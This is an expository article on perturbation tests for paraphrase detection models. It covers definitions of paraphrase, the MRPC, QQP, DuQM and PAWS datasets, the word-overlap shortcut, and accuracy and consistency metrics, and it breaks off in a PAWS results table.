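# Perturbation Tests of Paraphrase Models: Telling Meaning from Surface Form

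## Paraphrase detection and the word-overlap shortcut

Paraphrase detection, a standard problem in natural language processing, is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It helps question-and-answer websites merge duplicate questions and plagiarism checkers find copied passages that have been reworded. Researchers usually measure a model's success by having people label sentence pairs and counting how often the model's labels match the human ones.

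Sentences with the same meaning tend to share many words, and in most collections sentences with different meanings share fewer. A model can therefore score well by comparing vocabulary. Perturbation tests check whether a model does this. A researcher edits a sentence to change its meaning while keeping most of its words, or to change its words while keeping its meaning, and checks whether the model's judgement depends on the meaning rather than the wording.

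### Strict and loose paraphrase

The strict definition of paraphrase rests on entailment. One sentence entails another if a person who reads the first would infer that the second is most likely true. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, count two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They reason that if the meaning of a sentence lies in what follows from it and what it follows from, then two sentences with the same meaning must support the same inferences. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, use much the same definition but add that the sentences must not be identical. Applying the definition still takes some judgement. An earlier survey held that "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" does not mean quite the same as "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed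 the new bridge", because the first sentence leaves open whether the company finished the bridge. Liu and Soh accept the pair, since most readers would take both sentences the same way.

Linguists mostly use a looser definition of paraphrase. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, describe "quasi-paraphrases", which convey approximately the same meaning in different words. They count a school whose buses "seat 40 students each" and a school whose buses "cram in 40 students each" as a paraphrase pair, although the second wording implies a complaint. They list 25 kinds of edit that produce such pairs, including one that turns "at least 23" soldiers killed into "about 25". When two annotators judged ten pairs with approximate numbers, they accepted 95% of them on average. A test that changes numbers may therefore break a strict paraphrase but leave a loose one intact.

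Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, include a pair of news sentences that are paraphrases under one of the two definitions but not the other. The first is "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor." The second reports the same appointment and adds that Prince was Weill's "longtime confidant".

The second sentence entails the first, but not the reverse, because the first omits that Prince was Weill's confidant. The pair therefore fails the strict definition of paraphrase but meets the loose one, and both human judges accepted it. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) puts such pairs in a separate category, "reverse entailment", in which the paraphrase adds information to the original.

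### Two datasets and the definitions behind their labels

The Prince pair comes from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), a set of 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Dolan and Brockett started with articles grouped by topic and kept pairs of sentences that were similar in length and shared at least three words. A simple classifier then picked likely paraphrases from 49,375 candidates, and the researchers drew the final pairs at random from those. Two judges decided whether each pair was "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The judges labeled 3,900 pairs (67%) as paraphrases.

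MRPC's labels deliberately follow the loose definition. Dolan and Brockett write that most of the positive pairs show "mostly bidirectional entailments". Requiring full entailment in both directions would have left them with pairs of nearly identical strings. They tried to make the task more exact by giving the judges a checkbox for cases where one sentence fully entailed the other, but the work slowed and agreement between the judges fell. With the loose instructions, the judges agreed 84% of the time, though later researchers have disputed many of the labels.

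Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is far larger. The question-and-answer website Quora released it in 2017 with more than 400,000 pairs of questions, each labelled as duplicate or not. The company's announcement, which Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release* reproduces, defines duplicates strictly, as questions with identical intent. For example, one user might ask for "the most populous state in the USA" and another might ask which state "has the most people". Entailment does not apply directly to questions, because they are neither true nor false. Quora's rule is close to the nearest equivalent, which is that whatever fully answers one question fully answers the other.

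In practice, QQP's labels are looser than its nearly strict definition of a duplicate, and they are inconsistent. In one pair on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, one user asks why the unexamined life isn't worth living and another asks what Socrates meant by saying so. The pair is labeled "duplicate", although an explanation of the saying need not defend it. Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, found the opposite error in "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?", which are labeled as non-duplicates. If such labels are common, they limit the accuracy that any model can reach.

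Quora's first sample of question pairs contained many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added more non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions", which touch on similar topics without asking the same thing. Quora warned that the resulting dataset does not represent the questions people ask on the site.

### Three kinds of model

A **pair classifier** takes both sentences at once, usually joined into a single text with a separator between them, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be paraphrases. The best-known example is BERT, a neural network that Google first trained on more than three billion words of ordinary text. Researchers turn it into a paraphrase model by adding one output layer and continuing the training on labelled pairs, which is called fine-tuning. Because BERT processes the sentences together, each word in one can affect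 how the network represents each word in the other.

A **sentence encoder** takes one sentence and outputs a vector, or list of numbers. To compare two sentences, one encodes each separately and measures how similar the vectors are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. This saves computation, because a website can compute the vector of each stored question once and reuse it for every comparison. However, the comparison can't use any information that the encoder leaves out of the vector. The crudest encoder, a "bag of words", records which words occur and ignores their order. Instead of measuring similarity directly, the neural networks that Sharma and colleagues trained encode each question separately and then pass both vectors to a small classifier.

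A **prompted language model** takes an instruction containing the two sentences and outputs text. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, whether the sentences were "paraphrases" and told it to answer yes or no. This approach needs no labelled training pairs, so the definition of paraphrase has to come from the wording of the prompt and the model's earlier training.

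### Accuracy, base rate and threshold

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's label matches the human label. Interpreting it requires the base rate, the share of pairs in the test set that are paraphrases. Sharma and colleagues counted 404,290 labelled pairs in QQP, of which 36.9% are duplicates, so a program that always outputs "not paraphrase" is right on 63.1% of pairs. On MRPC, a program that always outputs "paraphrase" is right on 67%. An accuracy of 70% is therefore unimpressive on either dataset, though it would be respectable on one with equal numbers of both labels.

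Because of this imbalance, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a widely used collection of nine English language tasks that includes both datasets, reports F1 alongside accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct) and recall (the share of true paraphrases that the model finds). A model that labels every QQP pair as not a paraphrase gets an F1 of zero. F1 is less helpful on MRPC, where calling every pair a paraphrase gives a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 80%.

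Classifiers and encoders give each sentence pair a score, so they need a decision threshold, the score above which a pair counts as a paraphrase. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) used 0.5 for both classifier scores and cosine similarities in *PAWS*, a study of sentence pairs with reordered words. A higher threshold produces fewer false paraphrases but more missed ones.

A language model that answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but rewording the prompt can have an effect similar to moving one. When Michail and colleagues replaced "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent", Llama 3's error rate on MRPC rose from 23.6% to 45.9%. On a set that contained no paraphrases, the same change cut its false positives from 7.3% to 1.0%. The new wording made the model stricter rather than worse at reading, and stricter answers are more often counted as errors on MRPC because its labels are loose.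 MRPC's human judges also worked with the phrase "semantically equivalent", but they were told to interpret it loosely.

### Measuring lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two sentences have in common. There are two usual ways to compute it. Jaccard similarity treats each sentence as a set of distinct words, A and B, and divides the number of shared words by the number of words that occur in either:

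J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Liu and Soh use one minus this quantity, under the name "lexical deviation", after reducing each word to its dictionary form. The other measure, which Zhang and colleagues use, is the cosine of word counts. Write a_w for the number of times word w occurs in the first sentence and b_w for the number of times it occurs in the second. Then

cos(a, b) = Σ a_w b_w / (√Σ a_w² × √Σ b_w²)

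where each sum runs over all the words. Both measures go from 0, for no shared words, to 1. The cosine gives extra weight to repeated words, and Jaccard similarity ignores repetition.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which describe trips in opposite directions. Both contain the same six words, once each, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/6 = 1 and their cosine similarity is 6/(√6 × √6) = 1, the maximum for each measure. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase but scores lower against it. The two share four of seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and a cosine similarity of 4/(√6 × √5) ≈ 0.73.

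The table adds two pairs from QQP. One, about which state has the most people, is Quora's own example of a duplicate. Hugging Face lists the other as a non-duplicate. In that pair, one user asks how people can tell they are in love, and another asks in nearly the same words how they can tell they are "no more in love". The scores use the full original wording of each question, ignore capitalization, and count "state" and "states" as different words.

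| Pair | Jaccard | Cosine | Paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: New York to Florida, and Florida to New York | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |
| Questions: being in love, and being in love no more | 0.80 | 0.88 | no |
| Flights: from New York to Florida, and to Florida from NYC | 0.57 | 0.73 | yes |
| Questions: the most populous state, and the state with the most people | 0.31 | 0.61 | yes |

Both non-paraphrases score above both paraphrases, so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrases also accepts the non-paraphrases.

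### Why overlap works anyway

These four pairs are hand-picked. In ordinary data, by contrast, pairs with high word overlap are much more likely to be paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues looked for QQP pairs whose two questions contain exactly the same words the same number of times. They found about 1,000, of which 80% were paraphrases, compared with 37% of pairs in QQP as a whole. The way Quora assembled the dataset partly explains this. Two related questions on neighbouring topics normally differ in at least a few content words, so non-paraphrases with full overlap are rare.

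Sharma and colleagues trained three kinds of decision-tree model on simple hand-made measurements and averaged the results. With only the lengths of the questions, accuracy was 63.7%, barely above the lazy strategy. Adding the number of shared words raised it to 68.5%, and counting shared words without very common ones ("the", "of") raised it to 70.7%. With all 25 measurements, most of them variants of the shared-word count, accuracy reached 74.6%.

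Their best model overall was a neural network that adds up learned vectors for the words in each question, so it cannot represent word order. It scored 83.4%, while the best of the more elaborate networks that process words in sequence scored 82.3%. The network does more than count shared words, because its learned vectors place words of similar meaning near each other. Still, the result shows that a model can label more than 80% of QQP pairs correctly without representing who did what to whom. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that an encoder built on single words and adjacent word pairs reached 83.2% on ordinary QQP test data, against 90.5% for BERT.

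Word overlap in QQP is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to measure. Training penalizes a model only slightly for relying on it. If 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words are non-paraphrases, a model that labels all of these pairs paraphrases gets about 200 of 400,000 pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

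An ordinary test set will not reveal the problem either, because it was collected the same way and has the same shortage of counterexamples. Sharma and colleagues tried a harder split of the data, in which no question appeared in both the training and test sets. Their neural networks lost about 10 points, and models that had learned from particular words and phrases fell almost to the level of the lazy strategy. The tree models, which relied largely on overlap counts, did as well as before. The usual test on unseen questions therefore makes the shortcut look more robust than what the other models learned.

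MRPC has a different kind of gap because every pair had to share at least three words to be included. Dolan and Brockett point out that this rule excludes all paraphrases with no words in common, which they call "in many ways" the most interesting of all. A model can score perfectly on MRPC even if it has never been given a paraphrase with an entirely different vocabulary.

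## How perturbation test sets are built and scored

Ordinary datasets contain few sentence pairs with similar wording but different meanings, or the reverse, so researchers make such pairs themselves. They choose source sentences and a type of edit, generate candidates, discard the ones that read badly, have people label the rest, and check how many pairs have each label. Researchers can later mistake a problem introduced at any of these steps for a flaw in the model.

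### From a source sentence to a labelled pair

Researchers either take source sentences from real text, such as an existing test set or a search log, or invent them. Real sentences are closer to what a model handles in use, but invented ones are easier to control. *DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a test set of Chinese search questions, starts from questions such as "What fruit is low in fat?" Replacing "low" with "high" changes the question's meaning, while replacing "what" with "which" preserves it.

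The simplest way to make a test pair is to put an edited sentence next to its source. Researchers can also edit one side of a pair that people have already labelled. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) take two duplicate questions about how many people live in England and change "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, so that they are no longer duplicates. This method gives pairs with more varied wording, but it works mainly for turning duplicates into non-duplicates, because changing one word can easily separate two duplicates but rarely makes two different questions the same. For this reason, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) edited more duplicates than non-duplicates in *Polyjuice*.

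Candidates then need a fluency check, because an error on a garbled sentence reveals little about how a model handles meaning. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this check using two programs that replace words with synonyms until a model gives a wrong answer. RoBERTa, a retrained and stronger version of BERT, labelled 58.1% of one program's pairs correctly and 57.1% of the other's. On the pairs that human reviewers accepted as natural, it scored 81.5% and 87.8%, so its error rate fell by more than half in both cases. The reviewers also relabelled the pairs, so corrected labels may account for some of the improvement.

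People also have to label the pairs, since an edit does not always have the intended effect. Wu and colleagues had two annotators label each edited sentence and kept it only if their labels matched.

### Templates

Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method borrows from software testing. It mainly uses templates, which are sentences with gaps, such as "Is [name] a [profession]?" A program fills the gaps with every combination from lists of names and professions, so one template yields hundreds of questions. Adding "accredited" before the profession in a copy of each question gives hundreds of pairs that the researcher knows in advance are not duplicates. To lengthen the lists, the researcher picks suitable words from a language model's suggestions.

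CheckList also includes tests that edit real questions. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the model's answer. For example, the program replaces "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions of a pair, and counts a failure if the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. In a directional test, the answer should change in a known way, such as when the program replaces a name in only one of the questions. These tests can often run on unlabelled text because they compare a model's answers before and after an edit.

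Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on QQP and then applied these tests to both models. Ordinary accuracy on QQP was 91.1% for BERT and 91.3% for RoBERTa. The table shows the share of template pairs that each model labelled wrongly.

| Example pair | Duplicates? | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I become more vocal? / more outspoken? | yes | 22.8% | 39.2% |
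| How can I become more optimistic? / less pessimistic? | yes | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / before 10pm? | no | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Is Jordan Perry an advisor? / Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor? | no | 61.8% | 96.8% |
| How can I become a person who is not biased? / a biased person? | no | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| How can I become a positive person? / a person who is not negative? | yes | 81.6% | 88.6% |
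| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | yes | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | no | 97.4% | 100.0% |

These rates are surprising for models that label nine out of ten ordinary pairs correctly, but all the pairs in a test share a template, so one mistake can be counted hundreds of times. On questions about someone's life before and after "becoming an agent", BERT failed every pair and RoBERTa failed none. A failure rate of 100% shows that a model cannot handle a particular construction, but not how often it would go wrong on questions that people ask.

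Edits to real questions produced lower rates. Replacing a word with a synonym changed BERT's answer on 13.1% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 12.7%. Swapping the two questions changed BERT's answer on 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 2.2%, though their order cannot affect whether they are duplicates.

Templates make testing quick. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to find faults in the BERT model. Participants working without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests, with about seven cases each, and found 2.2 faults that they considered worth investigating. Those who had CheckList's templates and its list of language skills to test wrote an average of 13.5 tests, with about 198 cases each, and found 6.2 such faults.

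### Rule toolkits

A rule toolkit applies ready-made edits to whatever sentences the user supplies. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides 20 general edits and 60 for particular tasks. One rule replaces a word with its antonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and another turns "Tom has 3 sisters" into "Tom has 2 sisters". A third translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase.

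TextFlint checks its output automatically. It uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure how probable the new sentence is, calculates how much of the wording has changed, and uses a sentence encoder to estimate how similar the meanings are. The encoder check is weak for paraphrase tests because, if encoders rely on shared words, it will pass edits that change the meaning but keep the wording.

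Gui and colleagues also asked three native speakers to rate 100 original and edited texts for each edit from 1 to 5. In sentence-matching data, changing a number hardly affected the ratings, with plausibility going from 3.14 to 3.21 and grammaticality from 3.87 to 3.86. But a plausible, grammatical sentence can still have the wrong label. The toolkit's example of a synonym swap changes "He loves NLP" to "He likes NLP". Someone who loves NLP presumably likes it, but the reverse does not follow, so this is a paraphrase only under the loose definition.

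*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a more recent toolkit designed to measure whether meaning survives an edit, lists 68 named edits in 11 families, including typos, British spellings, synonym swaps and thousands separators (1000 becomes 1,000). The program applies one edit at a time, and rule-based edits always give the same output for the same input and settings. Previously, two studies could use "typos" to mean different edits, which made their results hard to compare.

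To check the edits, Tran had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge whether 313 pairs of original and edited text had the same meaning. It accepted all the formatting changes but only 74% of the word-level ones. The model might have approved pairs just because they looked alike, so Tran also recorded how many characters each edit changed. As a further control, he tested the model on edits that deliberately changed the content, and it accepted 15% of them.

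This check is useful but small, since it uses only six input texts. In at least one odd case, the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". A model that decides whether two texts mean the same thing is itself a paraphrase detector, so its labels can reflect the same shortcuts that a perturbation test is meant to expose. Because almost all of perturber's edits are meant to preserve meaning, someone building a paraphrase test would have to get the meaning-changing pairs elsewhere.

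### Hand-written contrast sets

Rules work best for edits that follow a pattern. For other edits, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts write them by hand. A contrast set is a small group of altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer from the original. In one set, the original sentence describes two similarly coloured dogs in a photograph, and the altered versions mention cats, three dogs, or dogs of different colours.

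The experts don't run a model on their edits while writing them, so that the set doesn't target one model's peculiarities. Gardner and colleagues argue that programs are poorly suited to this work, because a program that reliably changes the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already. This seems to be less of a problem for paraphrase tests, because a program can use a dictionary of antonyms to change "low" to "high" without analysing the rest of the sentence, and human labellers can catch the errors.

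The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them for paraphrase. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours. The researchers also answered a sample of one another's original and edited examples, a control that many perturbation studies lack. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. BERT fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, so harder or badly written examples cannot explain most of its loss. On a reading comprehension set, however, the researchers' score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so such examples may explain part of any model's loss there.

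### Edits written by language models

A language model can write the edits, so that people only have to label them. Wu and colleagues made one such generator, Polyjuice, by training GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user gives it a sentence and can also name an edit type, such as "negation", or mark the place to change. For example, when the user asks it to change a quantity in a sentence about a woman embracing a dog, it produces one with three dogs. An automatic filter drops any edit that makes the sentence much less probable. Crowd workers judged 76% of a sample of edited QQP questions to be "likely written by native speakers", so people still had to remove about a quarter of the output by hand.

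Wu and colleagues built a contrast set for QQP by keeping only the edits that changed the human label. A RoBERTa model scored 87.5% on the original pairs and 75.3% on the edited ones. Wu and colleagues estimate that labelling generated sentences took about 70% less effort than writing sentences from scratch.

Later models write more fluently, but the pairs they generate can still be mislabeled. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Instructions on Paraphrase Generation*, Vahtola, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for 25 pairs of each of Bhagat and Hovy's 25 kinds of paraphrase. On average, four annotators accepted 84.7% of the pairs as paraphrases, but they found that only 69.6% used the requested edit. When asked to change the viewpoint, as from "buy" to "sell", GPT-4 sometimes switched to the passive instead ("buy" to "be bought").

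If a researcher had labelled all these pairs "paraphrase" without checking, a model that agreed perfectly with the annotators would have scored only about 85%. Sorting the pairs by the requested edit would have been even less reliable. Human labels have limits too, since the annotators agreed only moderately on what counts as a paraphrase (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) suggests using language models to produce many edits cheaply and find where a model fails, then having people write more examples of the kind it gets wrong.

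### DuQM, from search log to test set

DuQM, built by researchers at Soochow University and the search company Baidu, combines most of these methods. The researchers started with questions from Baidu's search log. They used software to tag each question's parts of speech, names and grammatical structure, and to estimate which words mattered most. They then applied 32 kinds of edit in 13 subcategories, covering vocabulary, grammar, and features of everyday writing such as misspellings.

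Most edits replace or insert a single word. The new words came from dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms, lists of negation and time words, searches for similar-looking or similar-meaning words, and a language model that filled in a blank. For edits that swap two words, the researchers searched the log for pairs of real questions that differed in this way.

Zhu and colleagues then kept an edited question only if it also appeared in the search log, meaning that a user had typed it. This filter sets DuQM apart. A rule might turn a sensible question into one that nobody would ask, and the filter removes such questions without anyone having to define what sounds natural.

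Of the 10,167 pairs that reached the final review, linguists discarded 20 as ungrammatical or not fluent and 26 because they fitted no category, leaving 10,121. They also moved 972 pairs to a different category because the programs had not made the intended edit. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the majority label was kept. A senior linguist then checked a random tenth of the labels, and the annotators redid the work if more than 5% of those were wrong.

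To try out the set, the researchers trained six models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on LCQMC, which contains Chinese question pairs from Baidu's question-and-answer site. The models were nearly indistinguishable on the ordinary LCQMC test, where all six scored between 87.1% and 87.7%. On DuQM they ranged from 66.6% for BERT to 73.8% for the two largest models. Zhu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar material does not explain the drop, because the questions in LCQMC resemble search queries.

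Accuracy varied widely by type of edit, which the averages don't show. BERT was right on 86.6% of pairs in which one noun replaced another, as when "green card" becomes "visa" in a question about applying to the United States. It was right on 41.4% when the edit inserted a noun, turning a question about frying eggs into one about frying egg noodles. When the edit inserted an adverb, BERT was right on 3.7%, and none of the six models exceeded 6%. The example given for adverb insertion pairs "why burp" with "why always burp", which the annotators labelled as different questions. Many readers would accept that pair as a loose paraphrase, so some of these failures may come from a stricter definition of paraphrase than the one the models learned from LCQMC.

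### Why each edit needs a twin

A model that always answers "paraphrase" gets a perfect score on a test set that contains only paraphrases. The same problem can occur within a single type of edit. If every synonym swap preserves meaning, a model could score well on those swaps by recognising synonyms or by answering "paraphrase" to most pairs. To distinguish the two, the test set must also include, for each edited pair, a similar-looking pair with the opposite label.

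DuQM is a careful test, but it lacks such twins in 31 of its 32 edit types, because all the pairs within each of those types have the same label. About 72% of its pairs are non-paraphrases, so a program that always answered "not paraphrase" would score about 72%, better than four of the six trained models. Those models are not useless, though. On the 31 single-label edit types, BERT was right on about 75% of the paraphrases and 63% of the non-paraphrases. If the two labels count equally, BERT scores 69% and the program scores 50%.

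In DuQM, edits that look alike but have opposite effects on meaning mostly belong to different edit types. For instance, exchanging "fish" and "egg" in a question about eating them together preserves its meaning, while exchanging "Beijing" and "Shanghai" in a question about flights from one to the other changes it.

A fuller design also controls for word overlap. The table shows four pairs for the fruit question. The first pair comes from DuQM, and the other three are new examples. Overlap is measured as Jaccard similarity with "What fruit is low in fat?"

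| Second question | Overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| What fruit is high in fat? | 0.71 | no |
| Which fruit is low in fat? | 0.71 | yes |
| Which fruit contains the most fat? | 0.20 | no |
| Which fruit contains very little fat? | 0.20 | yes |

Both questions with high overlap share five of seven distinct words with the source, and both with low overlap share two of ten. A rule based only on overlap must give the same answer for both questions at each overlap level, so it will be right on exactly two of the four pairs at any threshold.

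Matching the overlap does not rule out other shortcuts, however. A model might pass this test by detecting "high" opposite "low" and "most" opposite "low". CheckList's two negation tests illustrate the problem. In the first, RoBERTa correctly labelled every pair with a simple added "not" as non-duplicates, so this test alone would have made its handling of negation look perfect. In the second, the meaning stays the same, as in "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", and RoBERTa failed 88.6% of the time. A model that treats any unmatched "not" as a sign of different meanings would produce nearly this pattern.

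### Accuracy by edit type and consistency

Accuracy by edit type is the share of correct answers among pairs made with the same edit. To combine the types into one score, researchers can count every pair equally (the micro average) or average the types' accuracies (the macro average). DuQM has 1,116 pairs with a changed number and 22 with a changed measure word, such as "a bunch of" flowers, so numbers count about fifty times as much as measure words in the micro average. BERT scores 66.6% by the micro average and 62.0% by the macro average.

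To measure consistency, the pairs are instead grouped by source sentence. Gardner and colleagues define consistency as the share of groups in which a model is right on every item, including the original. Suppose a researcher builds four pairs like those in the table above for each of four source questions, making 16 pairs, and tests two models on them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, question 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
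| Right answers, question 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Right answers, question 3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Right answers, question 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Consistency | 75% | 0% |

Both models give 12 right answers, but model A gets every pair right in three groups and every pair wrong in the fourth, perhaps because that group contains a word it never learned. Model B gets one pair wrong in every group. If that pair is always the one that swaps a word for its opposite, such as "low" for "high", model B's accuracy is 0% on that edit and 100% on the others, while model A scores 75% on each. Consistency shows that model B never gets a whole group right, and accuracy by edit type shows which edit it fails on.

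Consistency falls as groups grow, even if the model stays the same. A model that is right on 90% of items, with errors scattered at random, passes 81% of groups of two (0.9²) but only 66% of groups of four (0.9⁴). Random guessing passes 25% of groups of two and about 6% of groups of four. Consistency scores from test sets with different group sizes are therefore not comparable.

Grouping also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. In Tran's example from multiple-choice science questions, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged, because new errors roughly balanced lucky corrections.

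The QQP results from Polyjuice show what consistency can add to error rates when testing paraphrase models. RoBERTa was wrong on 12.5% of the original pairs and 24.7% of the edited ones, a total of 37.2%. Its consistency was 61.1%, so it failed 38.9% of the groups. If it had often been wrong both before and after an edit, it would have failed clearly fewer than 37.2% of the groups. Almost every failure must therefore have included both a right and a wrong answer. Because each edit had reversed the correct label, we would expect this result from a model that gives the same answer before and after the edit.

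## Word-order tests

Reordering a sentence doesn't change its words, so a model that compares only words cannot tell whether the reordering changed the meaning. Suitable pairs are hard to find because most reorderings are gibberish and QQP has few pairs with identical words. Zhang and colleagues therefore built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), which has over 100,000 pairs with nearly the same words and a more even mix of paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

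### Making a PAWS pair

The process starts with a sentence from QQP or Wikipedia. One program tags each word with its part of speech. Another tags the names of people, places and organisations, and its tags replace the parts of speech where its confidence is above 95%. The resulting sequence of tags is a template. For "flights from New York to Florida", the template would be roughly noun, preposition, place, preposition, place.

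A third program refills the template from left to right with the sentence's own words. It uses each word or name once, and only in a slot with a matching tag. In the flights example, "New York" and "Florida" can each fill either place slot. Longer sentences allow many fillings, so the program uses beam search, which after each slot keeps only the 100 partial sentences that a language model rates most probable.

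The program takes the most probable finished sentence that differs from the original and keeps it only if its log-likelihood is no more than 3.0 below the original's. If the logarithms are natural, the new sentence may be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of source sentences yield a result that passes. Hand-written rules also remove 99% of the pairs that only reorder a list, turning "A and B" into "B and A". Zhang and colleagues did this for variety, but it removes many swaps that preserve the meaning.

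Human raters then check each new sentence without seeing its source, and accept it, correct it (changing "a apple" to "an apple", for instance) or reject it. Five raters judge whether each remaining sentence is a paraphrase of its source, taking about 24 seconds per judgement.

Swapping words usually changes the meaning. The raters accepted 33% of the swapped Quora pairs and 12% of the Wikipedia ones as paraphrases. To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues added back-translations, which usually preserve the meaning. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, taking the five best translations in each direction, and kept results whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. One typical result moves "in 1953" from the end of a sentence to the beginning. Raters judged 26,897 of these pairs and accepted 94.9% as paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues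 did not back-translate the Quora questions because the translation programs handled them badly.

Some further pairs needed no rating. If a swapped sentence is not a paraphrase of its source but a back-translated one is, the two can't be paraphrases of each other, so they form a new non-paraphrase pair. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs in which neither sentence was a paraphrase of the source, because the two might still be paraphrases of each other.

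### The word-order inversion rate

To measure how much a back-translation had reordered a sentence, Zhang and colleagues matched each word in one sentence with the same word in the other. If a word occurs several times, its first occurrence goes with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two matched words cross if they come in one order in the first sentence and in the opposite order in the second. With n matched words there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them to check, so

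inversion rate = number of crossing pairs / (n(n − 1)/2)

In Zhang and colleagues' example, six words match, which gives 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs. Nine of these pairs cross, so the crossing rate is 9/15 = 0.6. The rate ranges from 0 for the same order to 1 for a complete reversal.

The rate measures only how much the word order changes, so a phrase with a higher rate can be closer in meaning to the original. *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (Zhang and Yang, 2019) compares "flights from New York to Florida" with two phrases that use the same six words. "Flights from Florida to New York" has five crossing pairs out of 15, a rate of 0.33, and describes a different trip. "Flights to Florida from New York" has six, a rate of 0.40, and describes the same trip. A rule that accepted the smaller reordering as a paraphrase and rejected the larger one would get both wrong.

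Zhang and colleagues required at least half of the back-translated pairs to have an inversion rate above 0.02. This threshold is low. Sentences in the Wikipedia part average about 21 words, which gives 210 word pairs, so moving one word five places is enough to pass it. The other half can have almost no reordering and differ only in a word or two, as when "formed the rock band" becomes "founded the rock band". PAWS is therefore partly a synonym test, at least for its paraphrase pairs.

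### Size, labels and agreement

| | Quora part | Wikipedia part |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs sent to raters | 16,280 | 50,000 |
| Swapped pairs after fluency check | 14,325 | 47,290 |
| Agreement before filtering | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Swapped pairs after filtering | 12,665 | 43,647 |
| Agreement after filtering | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Final size, with back-translations | 12,665 | 65,401 |
| Paraphrases in final set | 31.3% | 44.2% |

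Another 30,397 swapped Wikipedia pairs had no back-translated counterpart. They form an extra training set and bring the total to 108,463 pairs. Of the pairs in this extra set, 9.6% are paraphrases.

Agreement here is the share of individual judgements that match the majority of the five. It can't fall below 60%, and five people tossing coins would average about 69%, so 92.0% is a little less impressive than it looks, though still high for a paraphrase dataset. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. One excluded pair consisted of the question of why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters judged these to be different questions and two did not. Because such pairs were removed, the choice between a strict and a loose definition of paraphrase matters less for PAWS than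 for MRPC.

### Models trained only on QQP

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on ordinary QQP data and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS. The last column of the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all decision thresholds. A random ranking would score about 31%, the base rate.

| Model | How it compares sentences | Accuracy, QQP | Accuracy, PAWS | Area, PAWS |
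|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | Vectors from words and adjacent word pairs | 83.2% | 29.0% | 27.1% |
| BiLSTM | Vectors from a network that processes words in sequence | 86.3% | 34.8% | 37.9% |
| ESIM | Similar vectors, then a small classifier | 85.3% | 38.9% | 26.9% |
| DecAtt | Word-by-word matching, without order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| DIIN | Matching of words and short phrases | 89.2% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
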